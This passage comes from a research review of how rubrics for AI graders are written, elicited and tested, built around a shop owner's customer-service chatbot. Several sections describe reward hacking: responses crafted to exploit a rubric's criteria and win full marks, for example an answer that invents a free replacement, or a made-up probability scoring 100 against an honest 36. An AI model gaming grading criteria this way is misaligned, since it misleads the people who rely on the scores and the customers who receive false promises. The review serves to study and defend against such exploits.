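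Everyone then wrote prompts for two new programs. Their score was the average of the percentage of the experts' requirements they stated correctly and the percentage of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed their prompt.

| | Requirements training | Ordinary prompt training |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Gain in points | 19.1 | 0.7 |
| Gain when o3-mini followed the prompts | 23 | 2 |
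| People who changed a requirement when revising a prompt | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from people leaving out fewer requirements. Omissions in the first group fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while incorrect or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Prompts with more omissions also led to clearly worse programs, while the number of inaccurate requirements had almost no relation to program quality.

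Automatic rewriting couldn't replace the training. When Ma and colleagues ran the second group's prompts through a popular prompt optimizer, the group's gain rose to only 7.3 points. The optimizer could add common requirements, such as a message for a tied game, but it never added the unusual requirement "Cross out the winning cells" in 51 opportunities. A rule about which promises a particular shop keeps is at least as hard to guess.

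The result applies only partly to the owner. Participants could get the requirements from a working example, while she has to work out her own. Their tutor also had the experts' list, which doesn't exist for her shop. The trained group spent longer on the final test, 19 minutes compared with 14, so some of the gain may come from extra effort. Even after training, the average score was only 41%.

### When questions do harm

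More questions don't always produce a better rubric. Ma and colleagues warn that a model that asks about every vague instruction soon becomes tedious. A tired owner may start agreeing with whatever the model suggests.

Questions can also lead people to state requirements they didn't have before. In one GATE conversation, GPT-4 asked whether the person wanted to limit the length of email addresses, and the person replied that each part needed a limit of 128 characters. They may have already wanted this limit, or they may have made up a number because the question seemed to call for one. Li and colleagues looked for such influence by comparing the final judgments of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written paragraphs instead. The two groups answered similarly, so a general shift in one direction is unlikely, but the comparison couldn't detect changes that cancelled each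 other out.

Asking the shop owner "Should the chatbot offer unhappy customers something extra?" is risky because it is hard to say no, and a grader that takes a yes literally will reward offers the owner can't afford. It is safer to ask "What may the chatbot offer an unhappy customer?", because the owner can easily answer "nothing".

People can answer fluently about things they don't know. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton describes using these techniques on people who knew nothing about a subject and still produced plausible bodies of knowledge from common sense alone. An owner who has never shipped a kettle abroad could invent a sensible-sounding rule for foreign returns, and the grader would enforce it as strictly as it enforces the refund policy.

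Setting a target for new criteria probably increases this danger. The high importance ratings in the study by Bond and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, particularly those from the doctoral students, who gave their ratings about a week later, when any pressure to fill the page had passed. They rated the added objectives 7.3 on average and the original ones 7.7. But students rated only the objectives they had ticked on the master list, so filler that didn't match anything on the list would not have lowered the average.

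### A question sequence for the shop owner

The order below largely follows the advice of Bond and colleagues, who recommend that people write their own list before seeing anyone else's ideas. The evidence supports individual steps, but no experiment described here tests the whole sequence or applies it to grader criteria.

1. "What makes a reply to a customer good or bad?" The owner should answer on a blank page, because the students who saw sample objectives missed about three more than those who didn't.

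2. "Most people miss about half of what matters to them. Can you find four more?" This has the best support, from the randomized experiment with 295 students. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the first list, and she has four criteria.

3. "What else matters to the customer, to your staff and to the shop's finances?" Category names helped the doctoral students on a second attempt, but the evidence that they add anything to a warning is weak. They cost little to try.

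4. "A kettle fails after 45 days and the customer demands a new one. What may the chatbot offer?" GATE supports asking about specific cases, though its tasks had nothing to do with customer service. The owner might answer that the chatbot can give out the number of the manufacturer's repair service but must not promise a replacement. That is the criterion her rubric lacks. A model could ask about ten such cases in a few minutes.

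5. "What would a new employee need to read before checking this?" The support is indirect. Ferrari's domain experts tended to leave out facts about their own field, and Ma's trainees left out less after a tutor pointed to gaps. For the owner, the answer should include the 30-day limit and a list of what the shop will do for customers.

6. "Why does this matter?" Bond and colleagues recommend this question to analysts but did not test it. The answer may show the owner that a criterion, such as her word limit, is stricter than its purpose requires.

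7. A week later: "Would you still mark a reply down for this?" The doctoral students' delayed ratings show that people can make such judgments after a break, but not that the judgments weed out invented requirements. If she can't describe a reply that should lose points under a criterion, she should probably delete it.

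## Revising criteria after looking at outputs

Questions asked in advance can reveal only what the shop owner already wants or can imagine wanting. Judging the chatbot's actual replies may change her criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this change criteria drift. They observed it while studying EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and find checks that match their own judgments.

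### How EvalGen works

EvalGen starts from a prompt and a set of outputs that a model has already written in response to it.

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. Users can also write their own criteria first, or grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions.
2. The user decides whether ordinary code or an AI grader should check each criterion, and GPT-4 writes several versions of each check.
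3. While these versions run on the outputs, the user gives some of the outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that agrees best with the user's grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks agree with the grades, and a table lists every check's verdict on every output.

The report card uses two measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they reject. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the user graded output $i$ good and 0 if bad, and let $r_i$ be 1 if at least one check fails it. Then

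$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i (1-y_i)}, \qquad \text{FFR} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,r_i}{\sum_i y_i}.$$

A single alignment score combines the two:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1-\text{FFR})}{\text{coverage} + (1-\text{FFR})}.$$

Suppose the shop owner grades 20 replies and finds eight of them bad. If her checks reject six of the bad replies and three of the 12 good ones, coverage is 0.75, the false failure rate is 0.25 and alignment is 0.75. She then adds a check for false promises, which catches the other two bad replies but also rejects three more good ones. Coverage rises to 1, the false failure rate rises to 0.5, and alignment falls to 0.67. Because one failed check is enough to reject a reply, adding a check can never lower coverage or the false failure rate.

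Shankar and colleagues first tested EvalGen without outside users. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted information from 84 doctor-patient conversations and written 100 product descriptions, and two of the researchers graded all the outputs. They chose the criteria for EvalGen themselves and gave it 16 grades per task. They compared it with SPADE, an earlier tool that generates its own criteria, and gave SPADE all the grades.

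| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Having a person choose the criteria reduced the number of checks, and on the product task the checks also caught more bad outputs. But the checks were still poor. EvalGen's checks missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs and rejected 39% of the good product descriptions.

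### What nine practitioners changed

In the main study, nine practitioners each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. All had experience building systems with language models, so none was a non-expert. The prompt was for GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Participants could change the task, but only one did.

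Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this very useful. One of them discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant regretted starting with criteria and wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

Five of the nine people added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns, meaning names of particular people, places or things. At first they failed any output with one item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns.

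Hashtags caused a different difficulty. Given a tweet with "#Nike", GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes listed "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike". One participant had to reconsider whether "Nike" was acceptable. A second didn't want Nike listed at all if it appeared only in a hashtag, and a third wanted it listed without the symbol. The second and third participants received the same code, which looked for the hashtag character. It matched the third participant's grades but not the second's. Further grading couldn't have helped the second participant, because every version of the code GPT-4 had written got the criterion wrong in a similar way.

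Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the checks aligned with their grades. The ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, averaging 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people being unsure of their own criteria while grading. Three participants also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving one overall grade. One wanted to set a separate false failure rate for each criterion because only some failures were tolerable.

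Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully decide their criteria before they judge outputs. They also doubt that a longer session would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. Nine short sessions can't establish either claim. Most participants were working on a task the researchers had chosen, with no customers at stake, and the shop owner may have firmer views about her own shop. But more than half of these experienced developers changed their criteria within 40 minutes, so she should expect to change some of hers.

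### Discovering a standard or lowering it

In the proper-noun case, the participants may have realized that a list with one ordinary noun still served their purpose, so they had never meant "all". Or they may have seen how often GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the strict version and settled for what it could do. Shankar and colleagues write that participants reinterpreted criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", which is compatible with both explanations. The hashtag case is stronger evidence of discovery, because the outputs raised a question the participant had not yet answered.

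One of the participants with the proper-noun criterion twice graded an output bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. A tool that learns from such grades would learn a standard the person had already abandoned.

If the criteria are later used to optimize a model, relaxing a criterion means the model is optimized to meet a lower standard. Suppose a model lists three items, each with an independent 80% chance of being a proper noun. The output passes with probability $0.8^3 = 0.51$ if all three must be proper nouns, and with probability $0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.90$ if two are enough. Getting every item right would raise the pass rate by 49 percentage points under the strict criterion but by only 10 under the relaxed one, so relaxing the criterion removes most of the reward for improving.

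Education researchers were debating fixed criteria long before AI graders existed. Royce Sadler, an Australian specialist in assessment, argued against relying on them in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). A teacher may find that an essay is better or worse as a whole than its marks on the separate criteria suggest, or that what matters most about it isn't on the list. She must then either give a mark she doesn't believe in or break the rules she announced to her students. Sadler thought some criteria emerge only when an experienced judge reads the work.

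The false promise in the kettle example fits his argument well, because the owner could recognize it as a serious fault even though none of her four criteria mentions it. But while a teacher can apply a new criterion directly to the essay in front of her, someone has to write it down before an AI grader can use it to score thousands of replies.

Writing criteria before seeing any responses also has advantages. The grader then applies the same standard to the first response and the last, and a polished response is less likely to change what counts as good. That is a real risk, since the education students in Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment favored the well-written essay that missed the question. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people who begin with a draft may accept something merely adequate. Looking at outputs first might also narrow what people think of, much as sample objectives did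 for Bond's students.

The owner can follow both these arguments and Sadler's by writing a list early and not treating it as complete. The six participants in a preliminary study for *MetricMate*, by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, worked roughly this way. Four were software engineers and two were doctoral students in computing-related fields. They wrote criteria for a hospital chatbot that collects information from patients, using 50 patient messages and GPT-4o's replies. They started from their own expectations and revised them as they read.

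Participants could usually spot a poor reply but had trouble explaining what was wrong with it. One objected to a reply containing "it sucks" but could say only that replies should not be like that. Participants also disagreed with each other. One didn't want the chatbot to spend time on sympathetic small talk, while two others valued it as a sign of empathy. Reading more replies wouldn't necessarily have led them to agree, because they differed over how to treat patients.

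The owner could check whether she has lowered a standard by writing the reply she would most like to send and comparing it with a typical one from the chatbot. If, after reading 30 replies that never explain how to return a kettle, she starts counting any mention of the refund policy as solving the problem, both replies would pass even though she still clearly prefers hers. That would suggest she has lowered the standard. If she instead decides that giving the number of the manufacturer's repair service counts as a solution, she would probably accept that from an employee too. No study described here has tested this comparison.

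### What later tools show the author

Four later tools give users different kinds of feedback on their criteria. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) studies EvaluLLM, in which a grader compares outputs from several models in pairs. Users can choose the best output themselves without knowing which model wrote it, then see how often the grader agrees with them.

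*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows the grader's verdict and explanation beside the verdict the user expected. The tool runs each evaluation twice, changing the order of the options the second time, and flags the result in red if the verdict changes.

*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that breaks outputs into phrases. For each criterion, the tool picks out the relevant phrases, labels what each one does and rates it as positive or negative. In a text that explains the immune system to a child, for example, it might rate a phrase about cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" as engaging but unsuitable for the child's age. It also groups phrases with similar labels from many outputs on a map, so the person writing the criteria can see whether the grader rates them alike.

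*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool for scoring a collection of texts. Attune compares texts in pairs, proposes criteria from the reasons for each preference, and turns the comparisons into scores. A user who disagrees can drag a text to another score, edit the scoring rules or describe the change in a chat.

| Tool | People studied | Comparison | What people's responses or work showed |
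|---|---|---|---|
| EvalGen | 9 practitioners with experience of language models | None | Alignment rated 3.8 out of 7 on average |
| EvaluLLM | 8 data scientists and engineers | None | Interview comments |
| EvalAssist | Staff at IBM, where over 700 people have used it | Judging single outputs or pairs | Preferences, similar trust in both methods |
| Evalet | 10 people who had worked with language models | Same tool with only overall scores and explanations | 48% more problems found in the grader's evaluations, mixed success in correcting them |
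| Attune | 8 experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation | None | Scoring quality and sense of control both rated 4.0 out of 5 |

Participants in the EvaluLLM study had to write criteria for news headlines before they could see any. One struggled because of this, and another said people may not know, even in their own minds, what makes a headline good. Pan and colleagues recommend that people refine their criteria on a small sample of outputs first. Their interviews support the need for this step but didn't test whether it produces better criteria.

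Seeing outputs can also make criteria too narrow. Ashktorab and colleagues report that some users of EvalAssist fitted a criterion too closely to a single example, while others left key terms for the grader to interpret. If the shop owner reads a reply that invents a free mug for an unhappy customer, she might add "doesn't offer a free mug". The grader would then catch that reply but miss replies that offer a free replacement or an invented discount.

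Only the Evalet study compared how well people found and corrected a grader's mistakes with two versions of a tool. GPT-4o mini wrote 100 horror stories and 100 advertisements, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded them. Each participant reviewed one set with Evalet and the other with a version that gave an overall score and explanation for each text. Participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the grader's evaluations using Evalet and 2.3 using the other version. They said short phrases were easier to check and compare than whole texts.

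Finding problems didn't consistently help people correct them. Participants next tried to fix two known faults in the grading by rewriting the criterion or adding examples, and the researchers tested the corrections on new texts. The corrections worked in 77.0% of cases with Evalet and 72.7% without it for advertisements, but in only 24.9% with Evalet and 37.7% without it for horror stories. These differences could easily be chance, because only five people worked on each task with each version. Still, Kim and colleagues found a plausible cause for the lower rate with Evalet on horror stories, which is that Evalet made people add an entire extracted passage as an example even if they objected to only a few words of it.

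Evalet would probably help the shop owner catch the false promise. If the grader marked "we'll courier a new kettle tomorrow" as a positive contribution to solving the customer's problem, she could see that the promise had earned points. With only an overall score of 1.0, she would have no reason to look. But participants also said that Evalet made them lose track of each text as a whole, so they might overlook a reply that never answers the question even though each sentence is fine.

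Attune's participants were more like the shop owner, because several were experts in their field rather than in AI. Their favorable ratings don't show that Attune's scores were accurate. Chopra and colleagues tested accuracy separately, without participants. They gave Attune and an automatic prompt optimizer the same simulated feedback, then counted how often each one's score for a text exactly matched the human experts' score.

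| Feedback | Patient triage: Attune / optimizer | Essays: Attune / optimizer | Product search: Attune / optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 36% | 18% / 12% | 56% / 54% |
| One example per score | 63% / 46% | 43% / 31% | 57% / 54% |
| Scoring rules from the dataset | 86% / 78% | 58% / 41% | 62% / 56% |

Attune was more accurate throughout, but not always because it made better use of feedback. On triage, it led by 24 percentage points before receiving any feedback, but by only 8 with the full rules. On essays, its lead grew from 6 points to 17. The rules came from the datasets, and the researchers translated them into Attune's format, so the test doesn't show what accuracy the eight experts would have reached with their own corrections.

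### Finding faults by comparing attempts

The owner may not notice a missing criterion if she reads replies from only one chatbot. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding faults in a rubric by comparing several attempts at the same task. The Microsoft researchers illustrate it with a spreadsheet.

A user asks for a "Total" column on the third-quarter sheet and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires that the column exists, that each total is correct, and that no other sheet has changed. Three models attempt the task.

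| Attempt | What it does | What it reveals about the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First | Adds formulas that calculate the totals | Nothing by itself |
| Second | Pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers | No criterion asks for totals that update when the data changes |
| Third | Adds formulas, but also restyles a heading on another sheet | "Modified" may or may not include formatting |

The first two attempts get the same score, although the second will show wrong totals once someone corrects a sales figure. The third may pass or fail depending on the grader. These faults in the rubric are hard to see without looking at the attempts.

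RubricCraft, by Hasanbeig and colleagues, automates this comparison. One AI agent grades every attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence. A second looks for four kinds of fault: differences that no criterion covers, criteria that reject good work, criteria that the grader can't tell whether an attempt meets, and criteria that give every attempt the same verdict. A third agent repairs the rubric, and the process repeats until the rubric passes or the process reaches a limit. RubricCraft treats the last kind of fault only as a warning, because every attempt may satisfy an important safety rule.

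They tested RubricCraft on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each attempted every task. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it had to change matched a reference solution. As the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs when it used RubricCraft's rubrics, and 42.6% when it used plain rubrics it had written from the task and the original spreadsheet. It rejected none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted when it used RubricCraft's rubrics, and 2.6% when it used the plain ones.

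However, comparing attempts doesn't explain this improvement. Unlike the plain rubric writer, RubricCraft had access to the differences between the reference solution and the original spreadsheet when it wrote its rubrics. It also used a more carefully designed prompt. Hasanbeig and colleagues separated these effects by grading GPT-6 Astra's 105 wrong outputs on a slightly smaller set of tasks.

| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed (average of three gradings) |
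|---|---|
| Plain | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7% |
| Repaired using one attempt | 32.1% |
| Repaired using attempts from three models | 40.6% |

The first draft was almost as good as the rubric repaired using one attempt, so nearly all of the gain came from how RubricCraft wrote the draft. Using attempts from three models seems to have made the rubrics worse, but the reference solutions were not always right. AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs that only the three-model version made. They judged 11 improvements, four regressions and four neutral, and found errors in the reference solution for 11 of the 19 tasks. When the reference is wrong, a rubric that correctly passes an output that conflicts with it is scored as making a mistake.

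Some of the regressions came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Similarly, a person might relax a criterion because the chatbot keeps failing it. When every attempt fails, the criterion may be unfair or the models may share a weakness, and comparing their attempts can't show which.

The shop owner has no reference reply for each customer, but she could ask three models to answer the customer whose kettle failed after 45 days. One might refuse a refund, another might give the repair service's number, and a third might promise a replacement. Comparing the replies could remind her that she has never written down what the shop offers, but she would still have to decide which reply is right.

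A small set of replies may also fail to differ. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of replies, the chance that $N$ independent replies include at least one with the fault and one without it is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

If a chatbot makes a false promise in 5% of its replies, a sample of three replies has only a 14% chance of including both some that make the promise and some that don't. The chance is the same if training has raised the rate to 95%, because nearly all the replies would then make the promise. Comparing replies from before and after training would make such a change much easier to notice.

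### Faults that appear only after optimization

Neither the studies of these tools nor Hasanbeig and colleagues report optimizing a model against the finished criteria. Their results therefore concern outputs from models that weren't optimized to satisfy those criteria.

Reading outputs from before optimization can reveal a later fault if the fault is already fairly common. If it appears in one reply in 10,000, an owner who reads 300 replies has only a 3% chance of seeing it, although training could still make it common. In Mahmoud's medical experiment, a reward for including facts nearly tripled the length of the answers, and ordinary replies would not have shown the researchers that this would happen.

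A lack of examples can also give an author false confidence. Some participants in the Attune study added criteria of their own, found that none of the texts met them, and concluded that the tool's list was complete. The owner might similarly add "promises something the shop doesn't offer", find no such reply among the first hundred, and delete the criterion as unnecessary. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that appear in the texts it receives.

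The owner can look for some faults without waiting for the chatbot to produce them. Following Wiggins's test, she could try to write a bad reply that meets every criterion, or ask a model to write several. This can find faults that the current chatbot rarely commits, but only if somebody thinks of them.

She could also run a small trial optimization, starting with the simplest kind. Suppose she takes 30 past messages from customers who asked for a refund after the deadline, generates 16 replies to each, and reads only the reply with the highest score. If 5% of replies make a false promise and only those earn full marks, about 17 of the 30 replies she reads will make one. Among 30 replies chosen at random, she would expect one or two. The trial takes no more reading than the random sample, and it shows her the replies her criteria favor. She should judge them without looking at the scores,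 since a high score might persuade her that a reply is good.

This trial would still miss very rare faults, because 480 replies have less than a 5% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10,000. A short run of reinforcement learning could find more faults, because it makes rewarded replies more common. In Mahmoud's medical experiment, the weak grader was already giving a lot of undeserved credit at the first measurement, so an early check would have revealed the problem.

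None of the studies described here tested whether a small trial like this helps people repair their criteria before a full optimization. A trial could also end too soon. In the medical run described in *Rubric Dropout*, independently graded quality peaked after about 240 training steps, so a 100-step trial would probably have looked like a success.

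## Letting an AI model write or infer the criteria

The shop owner could also have a model draft criteria from a description of the task, or infer them from her choices between replies. Or she could write one broad principle, such as "treat customers well", and let the grader work out what it requires.

### Drafting criteria from a request

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well models draft criteria. They took 1,147 requests from existing datasets, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. They kept only difficult cases, such as pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. AI graders then picked the better response without a rubric, with one they had drafted from the request, and with one people had written from the request.

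| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

AI graders scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own (median 27), on a test where guessing would score 50%. Most of this difference seems to come from the criteria themselves, because human evaluators also did worse with AI-drafted rubrics. They were right 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini drafted and 92% with human ones, on 100 of the pairs. Having a model draft up to 32 rubrics per request made almost no difference, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria.

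In one case, a user asked what 120,000 would be worth after 30 years in savings but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric only checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. A model drafting criteria for the shop could make a similar mistake by requiring "a concrete remedy" without finding out which remedies the shop offers.

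The human rubrics came from nine expert annotators. Two people independently wrote criteria for each request, a senior reviewer merged their lists, and the team tested some of the merged lists on more responses. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a model's draft would beat the owner's four criteria.

The gap between a model's own rubrics and human ones is probably smaller on ordinary cases. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks, where it averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with one it wrote itself. Human rubrics could beat that 78.5% by at most 21.5 points, so a 27-point gap would be impossible there. Writing a rubric still made the grader worse, perhaps because generic criteria replaced a sound overall judgment.

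### Better drafting methods

Several teams have tried to improve on a single draft. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use responses from a strong and a weak model to decide which criteria are useful:

1. A model drafts five rubrics for a task.
2. A grader applies them to both sets of responses, and the system keeps the draft that best separates strong from weak.
3. The system adds criteria from the other drafts, from requirements stated in the request, and from flaws in responses that a model wrote to expose gaps.
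4. It removes criteria that the weak model meets more often than the strong one, and criteria that an evasive answer could meet.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubrics by ranking responses from eight models with them and with expert rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.359 for a single draft by GPT-5.1, 0.393 for the best competing method, and 0.428 for the finished rubric. On RubricBench, Rubricon scored only 59.8%. This figure counts only pairs with clearly different scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the table above, but it provides no evidence that the gap has closed.

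They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on health questions. With Rubricon's rubrics, its final score on physicians' criteria was 4.5% higher than with the strongest competing method's rubrics. They didn't train a model on the physicians' own rubrics for comparison. They still recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

The fourth step could remove the criterion the owner most needs. Rubricon calculates

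$$e(c) = \text{strong model's pass rate} - \text{weak model's pass rate}$$

for each criterion $c$ and removes any below −0.1. Suppose two of five replies from the strong model invent a free replacement and none of three from the weak model does. The criterion against false promises then gets $3/5 - 3/3 = -0.4$, and the system deletes it. Stronger models may usually be more careful, but the method assumes this instead of checking it.

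Model-written rubrics can be as good as expert-written ones when experts supply the standard in advance. For *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), finance experts wrote general guidance on evidence, calculations and points. GPT-5.6 Sol then researched the correct figures for each question and wrote a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checked the figures against their sources. Three in-house analysts compared these rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. The models could look up financial figures, but the shop's owner may be the only one who knows its rule for a kettle that fails after 45 days.

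Newer models seem to draft safer rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied evidence. One question called for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there had been no trials. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer that no such figure existed scored 36.

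Across 150 questions, such attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. The absolute rates are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues changed only how answers were checked for dishonesty, the rate for one set of 45 rubrics varied from 33.3% to 75.6%. Opus 5 also wrote and checked the attacks, which may have affected its result.

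Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reached just 60.3% on RubricBench with its own rubrics. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A drafted rubric can look complete and still give full marks to a bad response. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for such responses before training begins. In each round, a model tries to write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. A grader then checks that the response earns full marks, and another model checks that the flaw is real and serious.

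Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote rubrics with several methods, and GPT-4.1 mini used them to pick the better response in nine sets of pairs.

| Method | Average accuracy |
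|---|---|
| Direct draft | 70.1% |
| Model describes possible flaws but writes no bad response | 71.7% |
| Model writes responses that meet the rubric, without deliberate flaws | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric added little. Having it write a bad response, and checking that the response was really bad, worked much better. The rubrics also stayed short, growing on one benchmark from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

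Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a test that adjusts for response length, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on direct drafts and 24.3% after training with RubricArmor. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the win rate was 41.7% with direct drafts and 42.4% with RubricArmor.

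A model could easily write the shop reply that promises a free replacement and earns 10 out of 10. But the model that checks for flaws might consider the promise excellent service. The owner could do this check herself, because she knows at once which promises the shop can't keep. She would have to read only the bad replies that earned full marks.

### Inferring criteria from choices

People can often say which of two replies is better without being able to explain why, so a model might find the explanation for them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives an example from research writing. With the initial rubrics, a grader gave the model Muse Spark 1.1's writing an average score of 7.6 and human experts' writing 3.4. Another model then revised the instructions for making rubrics, using examples in which the grader had preferred the wrong text. After the revision, the experts' writing scored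 5.0 and the model's 2.7 on papers that hadn't been used in the process.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) infers reusable criteria, which is closer to the owner's task than writing a new rubric for every request. It starts with 1,000 pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 qualities on which the responses differ. The system then groups similar qualities, merges those that measure the same thing, and keeps about 20 that came up often.

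The criteria then go through a four-part audit, which checks whether each one is well formed, whether different graders apply it the same way, whether it helps predict people's choices, and whether a bad response can exploit it. For the last check, a model writes responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. Such a response counts as a successful attack if it scores at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which isn't shown the score, confirms the violation.

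The first repair drops criteria that distinguish responses but don't help predict which one people prefer. Length is a typical example, because people may prefer the longer response only about half the time. With this repair, graders correctly predicted 68.6% of new choices, up from 65.0%. Other methods of inferring criteria scored between 67.5% and 68.7%. The smallest grader, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

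The second repair rewrites criteria to block exploits, for example by naming something that should earn no credit or by capping the score. It cut successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely affected agreement between graders. Accuracy in predicting preferences stayed at about 65%. The attack rates are approximate, since human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model reported.

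Inferred criteria can work much better with more data and learned weights. Sun and colleagues used 36,591 preference pairs to build a collection of about 1,000 criteria, from which their system picks six for each request. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench with these criteria and 83.1% with human rubrics. Giving the six criteria equal weights lowered the score to 64.3%, so the learned weights accounted for most of the improvement over the grader's own rubrics. Some of the training data came from a dataset that RubricBench also draws on. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the similarity between the remaining data and the benchmark may still have raised the score.

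### What choices can't reveal

The owner would have perhaps a hundred choices to learn from, which would contain little information about rare faults. If 5% of replies make a false promise, only nine or ten of a hundred random pairs would contain exactly one such reply. If one reply in 10,000 does, even 1,000 pairs would probably contain none. Rare faults may also explain why Sun and colleagues' method did worst compared with human rubrics on safety, where it scored 83.8% against their 92.5%.

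A choice also doesn't show why the owner made it. If the replies with false promises are usually the warmest, she may choose them for their warmth, and a model could infer that she likes generous offers. More choices won't help unless some replies are warm or make a false promise, but not both.

Finally, some rules should apply whatever people prefer. Roy and colleagues exclude these rules, such as safety minimums and hard policy constraints, from PReMISE's scope. Their paper also describes a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days. The owner might well prefer that reply as a piece of writing, especially if she reads it as a customer would, but she wouldn't want the chatbot to send it, so she has to state the 30-day limit as a rule.

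### One broad principle

A rubric can be as short as one principle. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested such a rubric in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). In constitutional AI, a model's feedback based on written principles replaces human ratings in training. When the only principle was roughly to do what is best for humanity, the largest models became harmless assistants and stated no interest in power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over specific harms.

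Legal scholars face a similar trade-off between broad standards and detailed rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model fills in a broad principle from its training data and may favor views common there. The owner might learn how the grader interprets "treat customers well" only after it has scored thousands of replies.

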